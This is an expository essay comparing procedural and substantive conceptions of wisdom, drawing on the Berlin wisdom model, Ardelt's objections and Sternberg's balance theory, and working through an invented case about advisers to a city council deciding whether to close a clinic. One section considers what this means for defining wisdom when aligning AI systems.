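# Procedural and substantive conceptions of wisdom, and whether wisdom has a value-neutral core

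## What it means to define wisdom by process or by outcome

Wisdom is sound judgement in complex situations, especially those that involve how to live and how to treat other people. Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity, but the psychologist Paul Baltes, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, launched its scientific study only in the 1980s. Researchers still lack a single shared definition, according to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*

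They agree on part of the answer, and so do philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), thinkers from several traditions place some form of intellectual humility among the virtues central to a wise person, and many regard open-mindedness as essential. The disagreement is over whether thinking well in these ways is enough, since a person can know the limits of her knowledge, listen to everyone and still want something bad.

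A *procedural conception* of wisdom defines it by how a person reasons, whatever that person concludes or aims at. A *substantive conception* requires certain ends or values, such as a flourishing life or the common good (the shared interest of everyone affected). It may also require careful reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't make a person wise unless it serves those ends or values.

Most substantive conceptions judge wisdom by the outcome a person aims at, whether or not luck allows them to achieve it. A doctor who prescribes the best available treatment has not shown poor judgement if the patient reacts badly. Some philosophers, such as Stephen Grimm, ask for more and hold that a wise person in fact lives well. Sharon Ryan requires only a commitment to living well, since living well may be partly outside anyone's control. Others build success into the understanding itself. Swartwood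 (2022) holds that a person with practical wisdom reliably grasps how to live, which requires being right about it as well as careful.

Two researchers quoted by Knowable Magazine illustrate the contrast. Igor Grossmann, a social scientist at the University of Waterloo, defines wisdom as mental processes that make people more aware of their thoughts, goals and emotions in complex social situations and better able to regulate them. Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, says wiser people are better able to take a larger view and work toward the best outcome for everyone involved. Someone could meet Grossmann's definition while pursuing almost any purpose, whereas Ardelt's description specifies one.

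Ardelt herself makes a slightly different complaint, that Grossmann's approach leaves out emotional skills. Psychologists also disagree about whether wisdom is a set of personal qualities or a process of evaluating situations, a dispute that only partly overlaps with the one about ends. A swindler can have a quality such as comfort with uncertainty, while a process such as searching for the fairest arrangement would be carried out sincerely only by someone who cares about fairness.

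### Monitoring and steering one's own thinking

Much of wisdom, on a procedural conception, is metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes it as a broad set of skills people use to plan their mental efforts, identify their errors, revise their strategies, and accept or reject their conclusions. Everyday examples include judging whether one will remember a forgotten name, whether one can solve a problem, or whether an answer is likely to be true. Proust also describes the two-level account developed by the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. On the lower level, a person does the mental work, such as learning a list of dates. On the upper level, she keeps a running model of that work. Monitoring updates the model (she notices that she hasn't learned the later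 dates), and control uses it to direct the work (she goes back to them).

The chapter *Metacognition*, by Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, compares metacognition to a "top manager". Memory stores and retrieves information, while metacognition sets goals for learning, checks the quality of what memory holds and allocates time. Proust uses "procedural metacognition" to mean monitoring by feeling, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. This sense of "procedural" is unrelated to a procedural conception of wisdom.

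Wisdom researchers study the skills people use on problems that others see differently, rather than skills such as checking one's memory. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) call these skills perspectival metacognition, which means recognising the limits of one's view and coordinating several viewpoints. In their account, the aim is to understand a situation as clearly as possible when there may be no single correct answer.

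Clear thinking, however, is useful for bad aims as well as good ones. A burglar who doubts his memory of a floor plan and checks it again is monitoring his thinking as competently as a surgeon who looks twice at a scan.

### Two advisers and a clinic

Suppose a city council must decide whether to close a neighbourhood clinic. The building needs repairs, fewer patients come than before, and a property developer wants the site. The council asks two advisers for help.

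The decision is what Johnson and colleagues call an intractable problem, one that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot settle. The council has no common scale for adding up access to a doctor, public money and the life of a neighbourhood, and nobody can assign sensible probabilities to everything that might happen after a closure. Such problems give the procedural conception much of its appeal, because an observer who cannot say in advance which decision is right can still establish whether an adviser consulted the patients and admitted the gaps in his figures.

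Both advisers are good at admitting what they do not know, hearing every group and planning for several futures. The residents' adviser does this to find the best result for the people who live there, while the developer's adviser does it to get the quietest possible closure for the developer's benefit. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a questionnaire from Grossmann's research group, assesses four features of a person's thinking, and both advisers can show all four.

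| Feature of wise reasoning | The residents' adviser | The developer's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Admits that attendance figures do not show who would go without care | Admits that attendance figures do not show who would protest |
| Recognition of uncertainty and change | Plans for a neighbourhood that grows, shrinks or ages | Plans for a calm reaction, a petition or a lawsuit |
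| Consideration of several viewpoints | Hears patients, nurses, shopkeepers and taxpayers to learn what each would lose | Hears the same groups to learn what each would accept |
| Search for compromise | Looks for an arrangement in which no group bears the whole loss | Looks for the smallest concession that would end each group's opposition |

Both advisers therefore pass a procedural test, but only the residents' adviser passes a substantive one. They might still make the same recommendation, since she too could favour closure if the money saved would pay for better care a few streets away. The other adviser need not lie to anyone, and he may understand the neighbourhood as well as she does. His plan works because of that understanding.

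A defender of the procedural conception could object that he has not really considered the other viewpoints, since he gives them no weight of their own. But he has considered them thoroughly if considering means understanding what other people want and predicting how they will act. He fails the test if it requires him to treat their interests as reasons for or against the closure, but that is a requirement about ends, so the test would no longer be purely procedural.

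Researchers' own examples of wisdom raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Johnson and colleagues open with three wise people. Willa persuades her quarrelling children to put their relationship ahead of money. Daphne, a leading cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused the defeat. Willa's advice contains a judgement about what matters in life, and readers will assume that Daphne cares about her patient. Ron counts as wise although we aren't told what his candidate would do in office. His planning would be equally good whether the candidate would make an excellent mayor or a corrupt one.

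### Theories that mix the two

Few theories of wisdom are purely procedural or purely substantive. The entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes wise people in procedural terms, as showing intellectual humility and considering diverse perspectives, but also in substantive terms, as balancing competing interests for a common good and applying their knowledge under the guidance of ethical principles. The common wisdom model, which a task force of wisdom researchers published in 2020, combines a procedural element, the application of metacognition, with a substantive one, moral grounding. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, quote the model's short definition of wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving".

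Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) compare seven psychological models of wisdom in a preprint of their article. The table below separates the elements of each model that concern reasoning from those that concern ends or values.

| Model | Elements that concern how one reasons | Elements that concern ends or values |
|---|---|---|
| Sternberg's balance theory | Weighing the short term against the long term; adapting to circumstances or changing them | The common good; positive ethical values |
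| Berlin wisdom model | Knowledge of life and of strategies for it; attention to context; managing uncertainty | Value relativism (awareness that people's values and priorities differ, with tolerance of the difference) |
| Glück and Bluck's MORE life experience model | Managing uncertainty; openness; reflection; regulating emotion | None named outright |
| Ardelt's three-dimensional model | Recognising uncertainty and ignorance; questioning one's beliefs | Sympathy and compassion; valuing others |
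| Grossmann's wise reasoning model | Humility; taking and integrating perspectives; flexibility | None named outright |
| Common wisdom model | Attention to context; several perspectives; reflection; awareness of the limits of one's knowledge | Balancing one's own and others' interests; pursuit of truth; the common good |
| Glück and Weststrate's integrative model | Open-mindedness; metacognition; reflection | Care and concern for others |

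Four of the seven models include a moral end or a concern for other people, and two include neither. The Berlin model is harder to classify because it includes both noticing that people's values differ, which is a matter of understanding, and tolerating the difference, which looks more like a value. Johnson and colleagues chose the models themselves, so the count does not measure opinion across the whole field, but it does show that the mixture is common.

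Individual researchers do not divide neatly into two groups either. Grossmann and Ardelt disagree about what a definition of wisdom should include, yet both helped to write the common wisdom model. Kristjánsson and colleagues report that critics found the moral part of that model vague, and that Grossmann himself has called it "underspecified". Vague wording may help researchers with different views accept the same definition, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to decide a particular case.

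The clinic is such a case. The developer's adviser can meet every requirement in the middle column of the table, and only the right-hand column gives clear grounds for excluding him. A mixed theory that excludes him does so through its substantive part, and whose values belong in that part is still an open question.

### A definition for people who disagree

The question matters in practice for the design of AI systems, because a company that wants its system to show good judgement will have users who disagree about values, and it would like a definition of wisdom that all of them could accept. Johnson and colleagues describe this as a difficulty for AI alignment, the effort to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Some users want a system only to give accurate information, while others want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Cultures and religions differ over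 how much happiness matters compared with liberty. A company that trained its systems on present values might also entrench values that later generations would have reason to abandon. Johnson and colleagues therefore propose to align AI systems with the right strategies for reasoning "rather than the 'right' values". The proposal is attractive to the extent that those strategies are value-neutral, in the rough sense of not favouring one view of what is good over another.

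The clinic case poses a dilemma for this hope. If the company's definition of wisdom contains no values, the company can't use it to reject a system that reasons like the developer's adviser. If the company rewrites the definition to exclude him, it takes a side about whose interests count, and users who disagree no longer have the neutral definition they were promised.

Some philosophers, such as Dennis Whitcomb, would accept the first result. Whitcomb argues that even a deeply evil person could be wise, so on his view the developer's adviser may be a wise man with a bad aim. Aristotle and the Stoics held that nobody can be wise without being good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours their side as long as wisdom ranks among the highest human virtues. Whitcomb's view is consistent, but it would mean the company needs a safeguard other than wisdom.

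The second result may be easy or hard to accept, depending on how much the definition requires. Nearly everyone might agree that an adviser should not treat the people affected merely as obstacles. Requiring "the best result for residents" is more contentious, because it favours the clinic's present neighbours over taxpayers elsewhere in the city and families who might move into homes on the site. Residents may also disagree about how to weigh health care, housing and low taxes.

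The dilemma assumes that excellent reasoning can serve a bad aim indefinitely, which may not be true. Johnson and colleagues suggest that in many real situations, putting the common good first is the most effective way to handle life's difficulties, even for a self-interested person, because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and their reputations reach third parties. If that were generally true, skilled reasoners would come to serve others without the definition requiring it. They offer this only as a possibility, and the developer's adviser may be an exception. If he leaves the city after the vote and nobody learns whom he served, he has no future dealings or reputation there to protect.

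## The Berlin model and its value relativism criterion

The Berlin wisdom model is hard to class as procedural or substantive, mainly because of one of its five criteria, value relativism. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) describe the model and review their group's studies using it. They define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life.

They mean expertise in the ordinary sense. Glück's textbook chapter *Wisdom* traces the idea to research on expert knowledge, a major topic of cognitive psychology in the 1980s, when researchers compared chess experts with novices. Baltes and his colleagues argued that a person can become an expert on human life in a similar way. Some people are fascinated by questions such as how to live knowing that they will die, or how to be close to someone without giving up their independence. They watch how other lives turn out, read, and reflect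 on their own experience, and eventually they know enough to solve difficult problems and advise others.

Unlike chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, knowledge of life is what Baltes and Staudinger call an open and ill-defined field, which extends even to spiritual questions such as whether a divine being exists. They still assume that it has a core and that people can tell better answers from worse ones. As evidence, they report that many people, after some training, agree closely when they judge answers to life problems. They also warn that no single method, including their own, captures everything that wisdom means.

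### The five criteria

Raters judge an answer to a life problem by five criteria. Two of these, factual and procedural knowledge, matter in every kind of expertise. A good mechanic, for example, knows how engines work and how to repair them. Baltes and Staudinger regard lifespan contextualism, value relativism, and the recognition and management of uncertainty as specific to wisdom. In one problem from their studies, participants have to suggest what people should consider and do when they look back and realise that they have not achieved what they once planned.

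*Factual knowledge* covers human nature, the way people develop over a lifetime, relationships, social norms and the critical events of a life. Someone with plenty of it would know how ambitions tend to change with age. *Procedural knowledge* is know-how, such as ways of giving advice, weighing goals against each other and falling back on another plan. It would help a respondent suggest how to find a goal that is still within reach. (The name has nothing to do with a procedural conception of wisdom.)

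*Lifespan contextualism* means seeing a problem in the context of a whole life, including its past and future, family, work and friendships, and its cultural and historical setting. A respondent might ask whether a war or a sick parent got in the way before blaming the failure on laziness. *Value relativism* means acknowledging and tolerating differences in what people value. A respondent who prizes professional success would accept that this person may care more about having brought up children. *Recognition and management of uncertainty* means recognizing that thinking is fallible, that each person sees only part of reality, and that nobody fully knows the future. It also means finding ways to act well within those limits, for instance by trying out a new plan on a small scale.

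### From a life problem to a score

The test begins with practice in thinking aloud. The researchers then present a short problem about an invented person. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants have to say what she, or anyone else, should consider and do. They talk for as long as they like, and the researchers record and transcribe their answers.

Glück explains that ten trained raters then read the transcript, two for each criterion. Each rater marks on a seven-point scale how closely the answer resembles an ideally wise one, and the average of the ten marks is the participant's wisdom score. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it does well on every criterion, for example by scoring above 5 on each. This standard is demanding, since even clinical psychologists, who work on other people's life problems, averaged only 3.8 across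 two studies.

The scores are fairly stable. When adults retook the test within a year, their two results correlated at between .65 and .94, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position. The five criteria also correlate with one another, at between .50 and .77, so an answer that does well on one usually does well on the rest. But stable scores and agreement among raters don't establish that the test is neutral. Raters who learn from the same manual would agree even if it favoured a particular outlook.

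Baltes and Staudinger publish abbreviated versions of two answers to the marriage problem. The low-scoring respondent rejects marriage at 15 as utterly wrong and says that someone must tell the girl it isn't possible. When asked for more, the respondent says it would be irresponsible to support such a crazy idea. The high-scoring respondent agrees that marriage is, on average, not good for girls of that age, but adds that this girl might be terminally ill or have just lost her parents. She might also live in another culture or century, or have grown up with different values. The respondent also considers how to talk to her and what she may be feeling.

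The high-scoring answer would be more useful to an adviser, whatever she believes about marriage, because it gives her things to find out. The low-scoring answer is firm, but it is also short and shows no curiosity, so we can't tell from these two answers whether the firmness itself lowered the score.

### How far value relativism goes

Descriptions of the criterion differ in how demanding they are. Glück describes it as awareness and acceptance that people have different values and priorities. Someone who thinks arranged marriage is wrong can easily accept that her neighbours believe in it. Baltes and Staudinger ask for more when they write of tolerance, which requires her to restrain herself in some way. They also mention the relativity of individuals' and societies' values, which might mean that she should be less sure of her own.

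They write that wisdom does not imply "full-blown relativity of values" and that it includes an explicit concern with virtue and the common good. They also exempt "certain universal values" from relativism, citing the philosopher John Kekes, but they do not list these values.

Without a list, the researchers who train the raters, or the raters themselves, have to decide where tolerance should end. A respondent who refuses to bend the rule against marrying at 15 has understood something important if the rule protects a universal value, but looks parochial if it is a custom of modern Western societies. The published high-scoring answer treats the rule as holding on average and names another culture among the circumstances that might justify an exception. Many opponents of child marriage would say that tolerance should not extend to such an exception.

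Suppose another respondent believes, on religious grounds, that nobody in any culture should marry at 15. She says so, and asks who first suggested the marriage and whether the girl is pregnant, frightened or in love. She explains that the parents may see marriage as protection, proposes how to talk to them without insulting them, and admits she may have misread the girl's reasons. Her answer deserves high marks for knowledge, context and uncertainty. On value relativism, a rater looking for awareness of other people's values would mark her high, but a rater who wanted her to allow that the marriage might be right would mark her low.

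If eight raters gave her 6 points and the two scoring value relativism gave her 3, her average would be 5.4, far above the clinical psychologists' 3.8. A person with firm convictions can therefore score high, although this answer would still miss the standard for a wise one because it fell short on one criterion. On Baltes and Staudinger's own account, she need not lose any points if her conviction concerns a universal value.

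How raters treat such people in practice is unknown. The studies that Baltes and Staudinger review relate wisdom scores to age, profession, intelligence, personality and thinking style, but none compares people by their religious or moral convictions. Researchers could test this by giving raters pairs of answers that match in knowledge and detail but differ in how firm their verdicts are.

### Whether tolerance favours one outlook

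There is some indirect evidence that the scoring favors certain outlooks. One of the studies tested 33 measures of intelligence, personality and thinking style as predictors of wisdom scores. Among the thinking styles, the best predictors were a "judicial" style, which involves evaluating and comparing issues, and a "progressive" style, which involves moving beyond existing rules and tolerating ambiguity. Respondents who prefer established rules may therefore be at a disadvantage. But the correlation could also arise without any bias in the scoring, because people who enjoy ambiguous problems may have thought about them more and have more to say.

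Baltes (2004) draws a contrast that supports the same conclusion in the book manuscript *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue*. Religious writings, he observes, typically tie wisdom to a particular set of values, while more secular treatments include the recognition of uncertainty and of variation in values. By that description, two of the five Berlin criteria come from the secular tradition. The choice may reflect a view stated in one of the manuscript's section headings, that religion helps to specify wisdom but probably reduces its "transcultural validity". A definition built on Christian virtues, for example, would be hard to use in a study of Buddhists.

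Yet Baltes also lists Jesus, Buddha and Confucius among the people whom Westerners often name as wise, and Glück adds Martin Luther King and Mother Teresa. All of them had firm convictions about how to live. A test that counted firm conviction against a person would clash with the ordinary use of the word "wise".

Tolerance doesn't require doubt. People tolerate only what they dislike or disagree with, and a priest can patiently and tactfully counsel a couple who have left his church while remaining certain that they are mistaken. The criterion, as Baltes and Staudinger word it, also doesn't separate religious people from secular ones. A secular respondent who dismissed the girl's devout parents as backward should lose points, and so should a devout respondent who refused to consider an unbeliever's reasons. The kind of problem matters too, because the participants are advising a stranger,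 and some deference to the stranger's values is appropriate. Someone who advises tolerantly could still vote to ban marriage at 15.

The value relativism criterion isn't value-neutral, because it favors tolerance. It counts against anyone who believes in a duty to suppress rival ways of life, and it is easiest to meet for those who think people should largely choose for themselves. Tolerance of this kind is a value that many religious and moral traditions can endorse for their own reasons.

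Baltes and his colleagues checked for a narrower bias, that psychologists might do well because psychologists wrote the test. A panel of non-psychologists considered 156 people of public distinction and chose 21 as wise, none of them a psychologist. These nominees performed at least as well as clinical psychologists of similar age, and they did best of all on a problem about a friend who has decided to commit suicide. This is good evidence that the raters don't merely reward professional vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the test is neutral between moral outlooks, because the panel and the researchers may have admired the same kind of person.

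### Ardelt's objection and the Berlin reply

In 2004 Monika Ardelt objected that the Berlin researchers measure what people know rather than how wise they are. In her view, as Glück explains it, wisdom is a feature of someone's personality that combines a deep wish to understand life, a willingness to examine oneself and take different perspectives, and compassionate love for others. People gain it by living through hardship and changing as a result, and cannot get it from books. Baltes and his colleagues, by contrast, regard wisdom as a body of knowledge that can exist outside any individual, for example in proverbs.

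This disagreement affects whether wisdom requires good ends. A cruel person can learn as much from a book of advice as a kind one, but nobody can have compassionate love for others and be indifferent to what happens to them. The developer's adviser in the clinic case could earn points on the Berlin criteria by speaking knowledgeably about the residents' lives, their different priorities and the uncertain future of their neighbourhood, but he would not be wise on Ardelt's definition unless he also cared about the residents.

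Compassion is harder to measure than to define. In Ardelt's own test, participants rate how far they agree with 39 statements, such as "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone", and the adviser could simply agree. The Berlin test at least requires him to demonstrate what he knows, while Ardelt's relies on his honesty and on how well he knows himself.

Baltes and Kunzmann (2004), in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, replied that wisdom can legitimately be studied in several ways. One, which owes much to Western philosophy, treats it as an analytic theory of expert knowledge, judgement and advice. Another, closer to Asian traditions, looks for it in wise persons and what they produce. Baltes and Kunzmann hold that the theory describes an ideal that no actual person reaches: "Wise persons are approximations to wisdom, but they are not wisdom." They also rejected Ardelt's charge that their conception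 resembles "cold" cognition, or thought without feeling. They argued that their model includes emotional, motivational and social factors among the causes, correlates and consequences of wisdom.

The Berlin group has evidence that wisdom does not belong only to individuals. In one study, some participants discussed a problem with someone close to them, or imagined a conversation with a person of their choice. If they then had time to reflect, their scores rose by almost one standard deviation, a large gain. But Ardelt could cite the same result for her side, because a single conversation can supply a new point of view but is unlikely to produce the change of character she has in mind.

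The reply to the charge of coldness is only partly successful. The nominees' good results suggest that the test identifies people whom others regard as wise. Glück also reports that high scorers are more oriented than other people towards personal growth and supporting others. These findings make it less likely that a high scorer is a cynic, but they don't rule it out, because traits that correlate with wisdom aren't necessarily required for it. Four years before the exchange, Baltes and Staudinger had themselves written that, apart from such correlations and the work on nominees, no relevant evidence linked wisdom-related knowledge to behaviour. Staudinger later partly supported Ardelt's side by distinguishing general wisdom, about life and other people, from personal wisdom, about oneself. She argued that some people are wise about a stranger's troubles but have great difficulty with their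 own. She also helped to develop a separate test for personal wisdom, in which participants talk about how they behave as a friend.

Baltes and Staudinger listed use "for the good or well-being of oneself and that of others" among the general properties of wisdom, but not among the five criteria that raters apply. They treated it as something that accompanies nearly all of the criteria. By 2000 they worried that readers would conclude that their model ignored the common good, and they considered adding a sixth criterion for the intention behind a person's use of wisdom. Glück's later chapter still lists five. The sixth would have required raters to judge from a transcript whether the respondent meant well, and whose well-being should come first when people's interests conflict.

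## Sternberg's balance theory and the common good

The Berlin researchers considered a criterion for the intention behind a person's wisdom. Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist best known for his research on intelligence, made intention part of his definition of wisdom. In his balance theory, published in 1998, wisdom means applying tacit knowledge, mediated by values, towards a common good. The wise person pursues that good by balancing several kinds of interest and several ways of responding to circumstances.

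### The parts of the definition

*Tacit knowledge* is what people learn from experience, often without being able to put it into words. A receptionist at the clinic may know, for instance, which patients would stop seeing a doctor if the nearest one were a bus ride away. In *Teaching for wisdom*, Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin (2007) later widened this part of the definition to intelligence, creativity and knowledge in general. *Mediated by values* means that a person's values guide how she uses all of these.

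Sternberg divides the *interests* into three kinds in *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, a summary on his website. Intrapersonal interests are a person's own, such as prosperity, prestige or pleasure. Interpersonal interests involve other people and one's relationships with them. Extrapersonal interests belong to something larger, such as an organisation, a country or the environment. Even a choice that looks private usually involves all three. Someone deciding whether to take a teaching job has to consider her own career, her partner and children, and perhaps a city's need for teachers for newly arrived immigrants.

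Sternberg and colleagues use "interests" to cover points of view as well. They add that people sometimes hold different views because they want different things, as when teachers and school boards disagree over how to spend a small budget. Understanding the other side's view isn't enough to settle such a dispute, because both sides may still want the same money.

Later versions of the theory add a balance between the *short and the long term*. In the last part of the theory, the person responds to her situation. She can *adapt* to her environment, *shape* it to suit herself and others better, or *select* a new one, for example by leaving a job or a marriage. The city council could adapt to falling attendance by shortening the clinic's hours, shape its environment by raising money for repairs, or select a new one by moving the clinic to another building.

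### Where the developer's adviser fails

The developer's adviser can do most of this well. He knows tacitly which shopkeeper will start a petition, he has studied every group's short- and long-term interests, and he can compare shorter hours, repairs and a new building as competently as anyone.

He fails because of how he uses what he has learned about people's interests. Sternberg and colleagues write that wisdom is not involved when someone aims to maximise certain people's interests and minimise other people's. They apply this to someone else's self-interest as well as to one's own, so he can't defend himself by saying that he gains little from the closure and is only serving a client.

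The same rule could also count against the residents' adviser. She wants the best result for the people who live near the clinic, and she too would be favouring one group if she ignored taxpayers in the rest of the city. She satisfies the rule because she looks for an arrangement in which no group bears the whole loss. The developer is also affected, so a strict reading of the theory requires her to give his interests some weight.

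### Clever people who act foolishly

Sternberg includes the common good in his definition of wisdom because he thinks ability without that aim is dangerous. He and his colleagues contrast Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who used their knowledge for good ends, with Hitler and Stalin, who used theirs for bad ones. They also point out that average IQ has risen by about nine points per generation in more than a dozen countries, while wars, massacres and terrorism have continued. They write that people became, "if anything, less wise". This claim is weak, because nobody measured wisdom over the same period, and wars have many causes besides the character of the people who start them.

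Their account of clever fools is more useful. They list six fallacies that intelligent people are prone to, and illustrate each with the managers of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses.

| Fallacy | What the Enron managers did |
|---|---|
| Unrealistic optimism | Believed that shell companies could hide the losses and all would be well |
| Omniscience | Thought they knew how to run a company and did not learn from mistakes |
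| Omnipotence | Committed accounting fraud although they knew it was illegal |
| Invulnerability | Expected to get away with insider trading and misleading the public |
| Egocentrism | Enriched themselves at the expense of shareholders, employees and customers |
| Ethical disengagement | Ignored ethical principles in running the business |

The first four fallacies are largely mistakes about what the managers knew and what they could get away with. A defender of the procedural conception would expect intellectual humility to correct them, without any appeal to the common good. Only egocentrism and ethical disengagement are clearly faults in the managers' goals. Enron is therefore a poor test of which conception is right, because its managers had both kinds of failing.

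The developer's adviser is a better test. He is neither over-optimistic nor convinced that he knows everything, and he breaks no law. To call him a fool, Sternberg has to count neglecting other people's interests as a failure of judgement in itself, even when his advice succeeds. Someone who already holds a substantive conception of wisdom will agree, but others will reply that serving only his client's interests is a moral fault rather than foolishness.

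Sternberg has a practical reason for his definition of wisdom. He and his colleagues were designing a curriculum, Teaching for Wisdom, which builds exercises in wise thinking into American history lessons for middle-school pupils. They claim only that the definition proved useful for that purpose, not that it is the only one or the best. A school has good reason to care what its pupils will do with their abilities, and this is a strong argument for teaching concern for others, but it doesn't show that such concern is part of what "wisdom" means.

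### The 2019 revision

In *Why People Often Prefer Wise Guys to Guys Who Are Wise*, Sternberg and Glück (2019) present what they call an augmented balance theory, which covers how people receive wisdom as well as how they produce it. The theory keeps the common good and the three kinds of interest, but it requires the infusion of "positive ethical values", whereas the original definition mentioned only "values". Sternberg had used nearly the same words in an interview for evidencebasedwisdom's *Wisdom Profiles*, after a talk he gave in 2017.

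The new adjectives matter when someone pursues a good aim by bad means. Suppose a council official forges attendance figures to save a clinic that the whole city needs. He is seeking a common good and is guided by his values, whatever they are, so he could meet the 1998 wording. He would have trouble meeting the revised wording if honesty is among the positive ethical values. The change fits what Sternberg and colleagues wrote in 2007, that pupils should learn that means matter as well as ends. But it also adds a second moral requirement to the definition.

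### Whom people name as wise

Sternberg can also appeal to how people use the word "wise". When researchers ask for an example of a wise person, people often give names such as Gandhi, Jesus, Martin Luther King and Mother Teresa, according to Glück's textbook chapter, which cites Paulhus and colleagues (2002) and Weststrate, Ferrari and Ardelt (2016). Glück concludes that the most typical examples devoted their lives to a cause that involved the well-being of many people, and that they changed the world peacefully. She has an interest in this conclusion because she co-authored the revised theory, but the names do fit it.

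Moral figures dominate the typical examples of wisdom, but people don't seem to choose them whenever they are asked for an outstanding mind. Paulhus Lab's *Intelligence* describes similar surveys in which people named someone intelligent. Their answers fell into five types, which the researchers labelled scientific, artistic, entrepreneurial, moral and communicator.

Some people who are often named as wise fit the balance theory less well. Abraham Lincoln sought the good of a nation, but he did so through a civil war, and the slaveholders he defeated would hardly have agreed that he was seeking a common good. Socrates told the Athenians that he was serving their city, but people remember him mainly for showing that he and others knew less than they supposed. This makes him at least as good an example of intellectual humility as of public benefit.

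Weststrate, Ferrari and Ardelt collected examples from 209 Canadians and Americans and found three prototypes of a wise person: practical, philosophical and benevolent. Only the benevolent prototype is defined by concern for others. Weststrate concluded that there is more than one way to be wise, but added that each has merits for society, which Sternberg could take as partial support for his theory.

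Lists of people considered wise are limited evidence. People can name only those they have heard of, and someone who thinks wisely in private, or for a selfish purpose, is unlikely to become famous for wisdom. A feature can also be typical without being necessary. Most people asked to name a bird will choose one that flies, but they still count penguins as birds.

Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, suggests an experiment that would come closer to an answer. Participants would read about a person handling a difficult situation and rate how wise that person was. Some would read that the behaviour came from "cold" thinking, and others that it came from compassion. If the ratings fell sharply when only the motive changed, that would be good evidence that people treat the motive as part of wisdom. The developer's adviser would suit such a study.

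### Who counts, and for how much

A theory based on the common good needs a way to decide whose good counts. In the same article, Glück gives a family, an institution and a nation as examples of groups whose common good a wise person might seek. The developer's adviser could try to use this, since his client's firm is an institution. He carefully balances the interests of its employees and shareholders, and a quiet closure may well be best for all of them.

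Sternberg would answer that the firm is too small a group, because he and his colleagues describe the common good as one in which everyone wins, "not only those with whom one identifies". But their definition doesn't specify who counts as "everyone". In the city's case, it might include people who will move there in twenty years, and patients from the next town who use the clinic without paying taxes for it. Sternberg's inclusion of long-term and environmental interests suggests a broad group, but people with different moral and political views would set its limits differently.

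Weighting raises a similar problem. Sternberg explains that balancing interests can mean giving them different weights, depending on how far a given option contributes to a common good. Unequal weights are sensible, since a patient's access to insulin should count for more than a neighbour's view of the car park. But the council wants to weigh the interests to find out what the common good is, and on this account it would need to know that before it could set the weights.

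Sternberg concedes that the common good has no obvious or generally accepted definition, but replies that a large part of wisdom lies in finding a truly common good and persuading others of its suitability. This is reasonable for a theory of individual judgement, because no formula could settle every case in advance. It is less helpful to someone trying to identify the wise adviser, because she would have to recognise the common good herself to know which adviser had found it. The developer's adviser may also be the more persuasive of the two.

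### Whose values mediate

The phrase "positive ethical values" raises the question of who decides which values are positive. Sternberg has answered it mainly as an educator. In a text on the website Wisdom Page, he denies that he sets out to teach values. He wants children to arrive for themselves at good values that serve society as a whole. Sternberg and colleagues likewise reject force-feeding values to students and want them to work out their own "prosocial" values, which favour helping others.

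Pupils therefore have some freedom to choose their values, within limits. One may come to care most about loyalty and another about equality, and both can succeed. A pupil who reflected just as carefully and decided that only his own family mattered would not have developed the kind of values the programme is meant to encourage. Most parents would accept that limit, but it means the programme does not leave the choice of ends entirely to pupils.

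The psychologist Diane Halpern (2001), in *Why Wisdom?*, agrees with Sternberg that children can learn to think from several perspectives, but finds it more meaningful to treat wisdom as critical thinking within a system of values. Her definition explicitly ties wisdom to values but leaves open which system to use. The developer's adviser could therefore be wise within a commercial system, unless only some systems are acceptable, in which case Halpern needs the same list of acceptable values that Sternberg does.

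### When interests cannot be reconciled

In their book *Wisdom*, Sternberg and Glück write that people typically need wisdom when questions get difficult, often because interests diverge. Sternberg's balance theory should therefore work best when people want incompatible things.

Suppose the council could score how much each group would gain or lose from each of three options. The numbers below are invented.

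| Option | Patients | Taxpayers | Developer | Total, equal weights | Total, patients count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the clinic where it is | +6 | −4 | −3 | −1 | +11 |
| Close it | −5 | +4 | +6 | +5 | −5 |
| Move it to a smaller building nearby | +3 | +1 | +4 | +8 | +14 |

Moving the clinic is the best option under both sets of weights, and every group gains from it. The balance theory handles this situation well. Sternberg and colleagues allow that a common good may be better for some people than for others, so it doesn't matter that the developer gains more than the taxpayers. The instruction to consider adapting, shaping and selecting also helps in practice, because a council that had asked only whether to keep the clinic or close it might never have thought of moving it.

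If no other building is available, either remaining option leaves somebody worse off, so there is no common good in the sense of an outcome that benefits everyone. The council could use a weaker sense, the best result overall, but then the choice depends on how it weights people's interests. It should close the clinic if the weights are equal, but keep it if patients count triple. Being told to balance the interests doesn't help the council choose between these weightings.

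Sternberg and colleagues offer some hope that such cases are rarer than they seem. They want teachers to show pupils how much people depend on one another, since "a rising tide raises all ships". Over a long enough period, taxpayers who paid for the clinic might save money on emergency care. Many conflicts may ease in this way, but their own history lessons include one that is harder to resolve. They want pupils to see that the people one group calls settlers may be invaders to another, and that Mexico lost roughly half its territory. A pupil can understand both sides thoroughly and still not know which should have had the land, since they could not both have it.

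The theory restricts a wise adviser's motives more than their choices. An adviser who treats the patients' losses as unimportant doesn't count as wise, whatever he recommends. But two advisers who care about everyone affected could both count as wise and still recommend opposite things, one because she gives priority to the sick and the other because he counts each person's gains and losses equally.

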